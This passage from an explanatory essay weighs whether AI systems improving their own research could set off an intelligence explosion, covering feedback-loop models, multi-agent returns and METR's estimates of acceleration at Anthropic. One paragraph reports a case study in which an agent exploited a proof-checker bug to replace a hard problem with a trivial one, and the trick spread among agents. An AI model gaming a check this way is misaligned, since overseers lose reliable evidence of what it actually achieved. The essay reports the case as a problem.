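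| Many agents | Large groups of AGI systems divide up the work and specialise | Every agent needs computation and energy; coordination takes more effort as the group grows |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems improve the code, data or organisation of their successors | Experiments and chip-making take time and money; repeated training on a system's own output can stall or make it worse; tests stop giving useful feedback |

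Progress on one route can help with the others. Only scaling has a record long enough to extrapolate from. The paper leaves open how large each friction is.

A less familiar problem is that a system that improves itself needs a test to tell which changes are improvements, and a powerful system may find flaws in any test it is given. The paper describes a case study in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several agents reported the cheating but had no way to stop it.

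People may also deliberately slow the process, through regulation or in response to accidents or public opposition. According to the paper, economic and military competition could override such efforts.

### More copies or better thinking

A system could meet this definition of superintelligence even if no single copy of it thought better than a human expert. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would run about ten times as fast and never stop. At that rate, 2,000 copies could do the 100,000 years of work in one year, if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

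Some work divides up well. A thousand agents can test a thousand drug candidates at once. A long proof in which each step depends on the one before gets little benefit from extra agents, although a faster agent would finish it sooner. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 research problems, has a 1% chance per attempt on another 30, and has no chance on the remaining 30. A single agent solves about 40, a hundred agents working independently solve about 59, and a thousand solve 70, which is the most that any number of agents could solve.

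Naam reviewed experiments with groups of agents and, based on the clearest evidence he found, thinks that gains on hard problems are roughly logarithmic or worse. Each tenfold increase in agents would then add the same amount or less. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume far better returns. He cites one model in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and another in which doubling research labour speeds up software improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

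His evidence applies best to a group working on one hard problem. A research field has many problems, so a thousand agents can each take a different one. People also specialise and build on one another's results, which lets them achieve things none of them could alone. *From AGI to ASI* says it is unclear how far copies of one model can do the same, since today's agents mostly gain from working in parallel and hardly specialise.

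OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows what a large group of AI agents can do. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of running time in total. But someone would have to give the same problem to a hundred agents and see how far they got to find out how much the size of the group contributed.

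### A simple model of the feedback loop

Recursive improvement gets the most attention because it could produce both more copies and better thinking. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". A simple model shows what other conditions an explosion would require.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Now suppose some discovery doubles software efficiency. The same chips can do twice as much research, which leads to $r$ further doublings of efficiency. These allow still more research, which leads to another $r^2$ doublings, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total number of doublings is

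$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

| $r$ | Total doublings | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit in the model | No limit in the model |

If $r$ is above 1, each round brings more doublings than the last, and growth accelerates until something outside the model limits it. If $r$ is below 1, the loop amplifies progress but can't keep it accelerating. The amplification can still be very large, and when $r is close to 1, a small error in $r$ greatly changes its estimated size.

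The model does not include the time each round takes. If $r$ is 1.2, the initial doubling and four further rounds give about 7.4 doublings, or a 170-fold gain. At six months a round, that takes two years. If rounds stay the same length, growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is finite at every date. In some versions of the "singularity", efficiency becomes infinite by a certain date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is impossible unless the time for one round rapidly approaches zero. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so developers would have to shorten that too.

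The model also leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If twice as many automated researchers share the same chips, each gets half as much computation for experiments. With more efficient software, some experiments need less computation, but researchers may have to test other ideas at full scale.

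$r$ is also unlikely to stay constant. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process that are easy to optimise, and progress then depends on the parts it can't improve. But better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This wider loop is slower, but it could sustain acceleration even if software research alone could not.

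### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not given enough evidence for such an unusual claim. The prediction requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and he gives several reasons to expect that it won't. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, one slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually restrict growth. Large increases in computing power have also often led to only modest improvements in what computers can do.

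Chess shows why the last reason matters. A post on CITP, a blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers what would happen if designing better machines had diminishing returns similar to those in chess. If intelligence $I$ grows at a rate proportional to $\log I$, then after time $T$ it has grown roughly as $T\log T$, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The post calls such returns very plausible but says nobody can be sure. The calculation also requires measuring intelligence on a scale with equal steps, whereas $r$ requires only a measure of software efficiency.

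The best reply to Thorstad is that $r$ already allows for diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues from past data that the feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome them. Computer chips show how this is possible. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the chip industry now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up its rate of progress, so ideas have become much harder to find. That is just over four doublings of researchers. At 1.5-fold growth a year, computation per dollar doubles about 23 times in 40 years, so each doubling of researchers went with more than five doublings of computation per dollar.

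Chips would probably have set off an explosion if they could have done the research themselves, but they couldn't, because chip-making also needs factories, materials and machine tools. Thorstad's point about slow parts of the process is therefore harder to answer than his point about ideas. In AI research, the slow parts are likely to be large experiments and whatever work still needs people.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

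Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop in AI research can sustain itself. They dropped the assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, and instead used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the effect.

1. Software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year, so one doubling of research effort gives about one doubling of efficiency.
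2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. Each point raises research effort by about 9%, so 4.5 points raise it by nearly half.

The loop would sustain itself only if research effort doubled in the last step, which would require an increase of roughly 15% per point. The estimates correspond to an $r$ of about 0.56, at which an initial doubling of efficiency grows to a gain of about fivefold.

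The 9% is based on estimates by Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But they also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If we use tenfold instead of threefold and change nothing else, $r$ rises to about 1.2 and the loop sustains itself. If Claude only doubled productivity, $r$ falls back to about 0.6. We therefore can't tell from current data which side of the threshold AI research is on. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each index point to grow as models improve.

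Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If he is measuring the same thing, $r$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds little to each improvement.

Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Without human help, its models completed 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and their 80% time horizon on research tasks was about 15 minutes. Naam would have expected a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol based on benchmark scores. He accepts that the tasks are different, but a 16-fold gap is a good reason not to use coding benchmarks to forecast automated research. The records end in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

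Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens alone had caused the increase in experiments, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. But the number of experiments also depends on chip supply, and AI may have helped researchers choose better experiments instead of running more.

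The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. As Noahpinion reports, they find that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs make an intelligence explosion less likely, but most of the money so far has gone to human researchers and chips, so the trend could change if AI systems took over the researchers' work and became cheaper each year.

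### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a fast loop is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

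The figure depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") also reports METR's caveats that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

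A doubling of speed also doesn't show that $r$ is above 1. Training computation was still growing at its usual rate, and the test for a self-sustaining loop is whether progress accelerates when such inputs stay fixed. When they grow steadily, a loop with $r=0.7$ eventually multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by $1/(1-0.7)\approx 3.3$. If efficiency used to grow threefold a year and training computation fourfold, software accounted for about 44% of the growth in effective compute. The overall rate then becomes

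$$0.56+0.44\times 3.3\approx 2.0$$

times what it was. So a loop well below the threshold could explain all of METR's result. A stronger loop that had only just started could explain it too.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. If the staff are right, the fact that the company as a whole only doubled its pace suggests that something other than their individual speed limits its research.

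METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He defends the removal of key evidence from the report, saying the evidence could show other developers how to go faster.

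### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects this last limit to disappear quickly. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, he recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks AI research will go the same way, because much of it also consists of trying many ideas, combining results from neighbouring fields and checking what works. Where developers can check answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice, he says, models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

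The comparison works well for some of the research. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or a small model reaches a lower loss, and models already do well at such tasks. But checking a proof takes almost no computation, while checking an idea about training a frontier model may take a large share of a company's chips for weeks. Success is also harder to define, because nobody has a quick test for whether a change will make a model better at work that takes months. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, which suggests that this part of the research is still difficult to automate.

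If Patel is right about only the easily checked part, progress may be fast but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possibility in detail. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, so progress in those could accelerate while progress in law, management or medicine continued at its old pace. Naam already counts game-playing programs as narrow superintelligence and expects the same in formal mathematics and parts of programming. A narrow system like this would not meet the definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, which covers virtually all fields, unless it also discovered a way for models to learn efficiently from ordinary experience.

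Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, expects steady progress to be enough to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. His forecast depends on the earlier steps continuing to hold, including the supply of money and chips and the spread of AI's abilities to work that is hard to check. Steady progress would also give people more time to respond than an explosion would. In either case, some work would take as long as before. A more intelligent system could design a better drug trial or predict which drugs will fail, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years.
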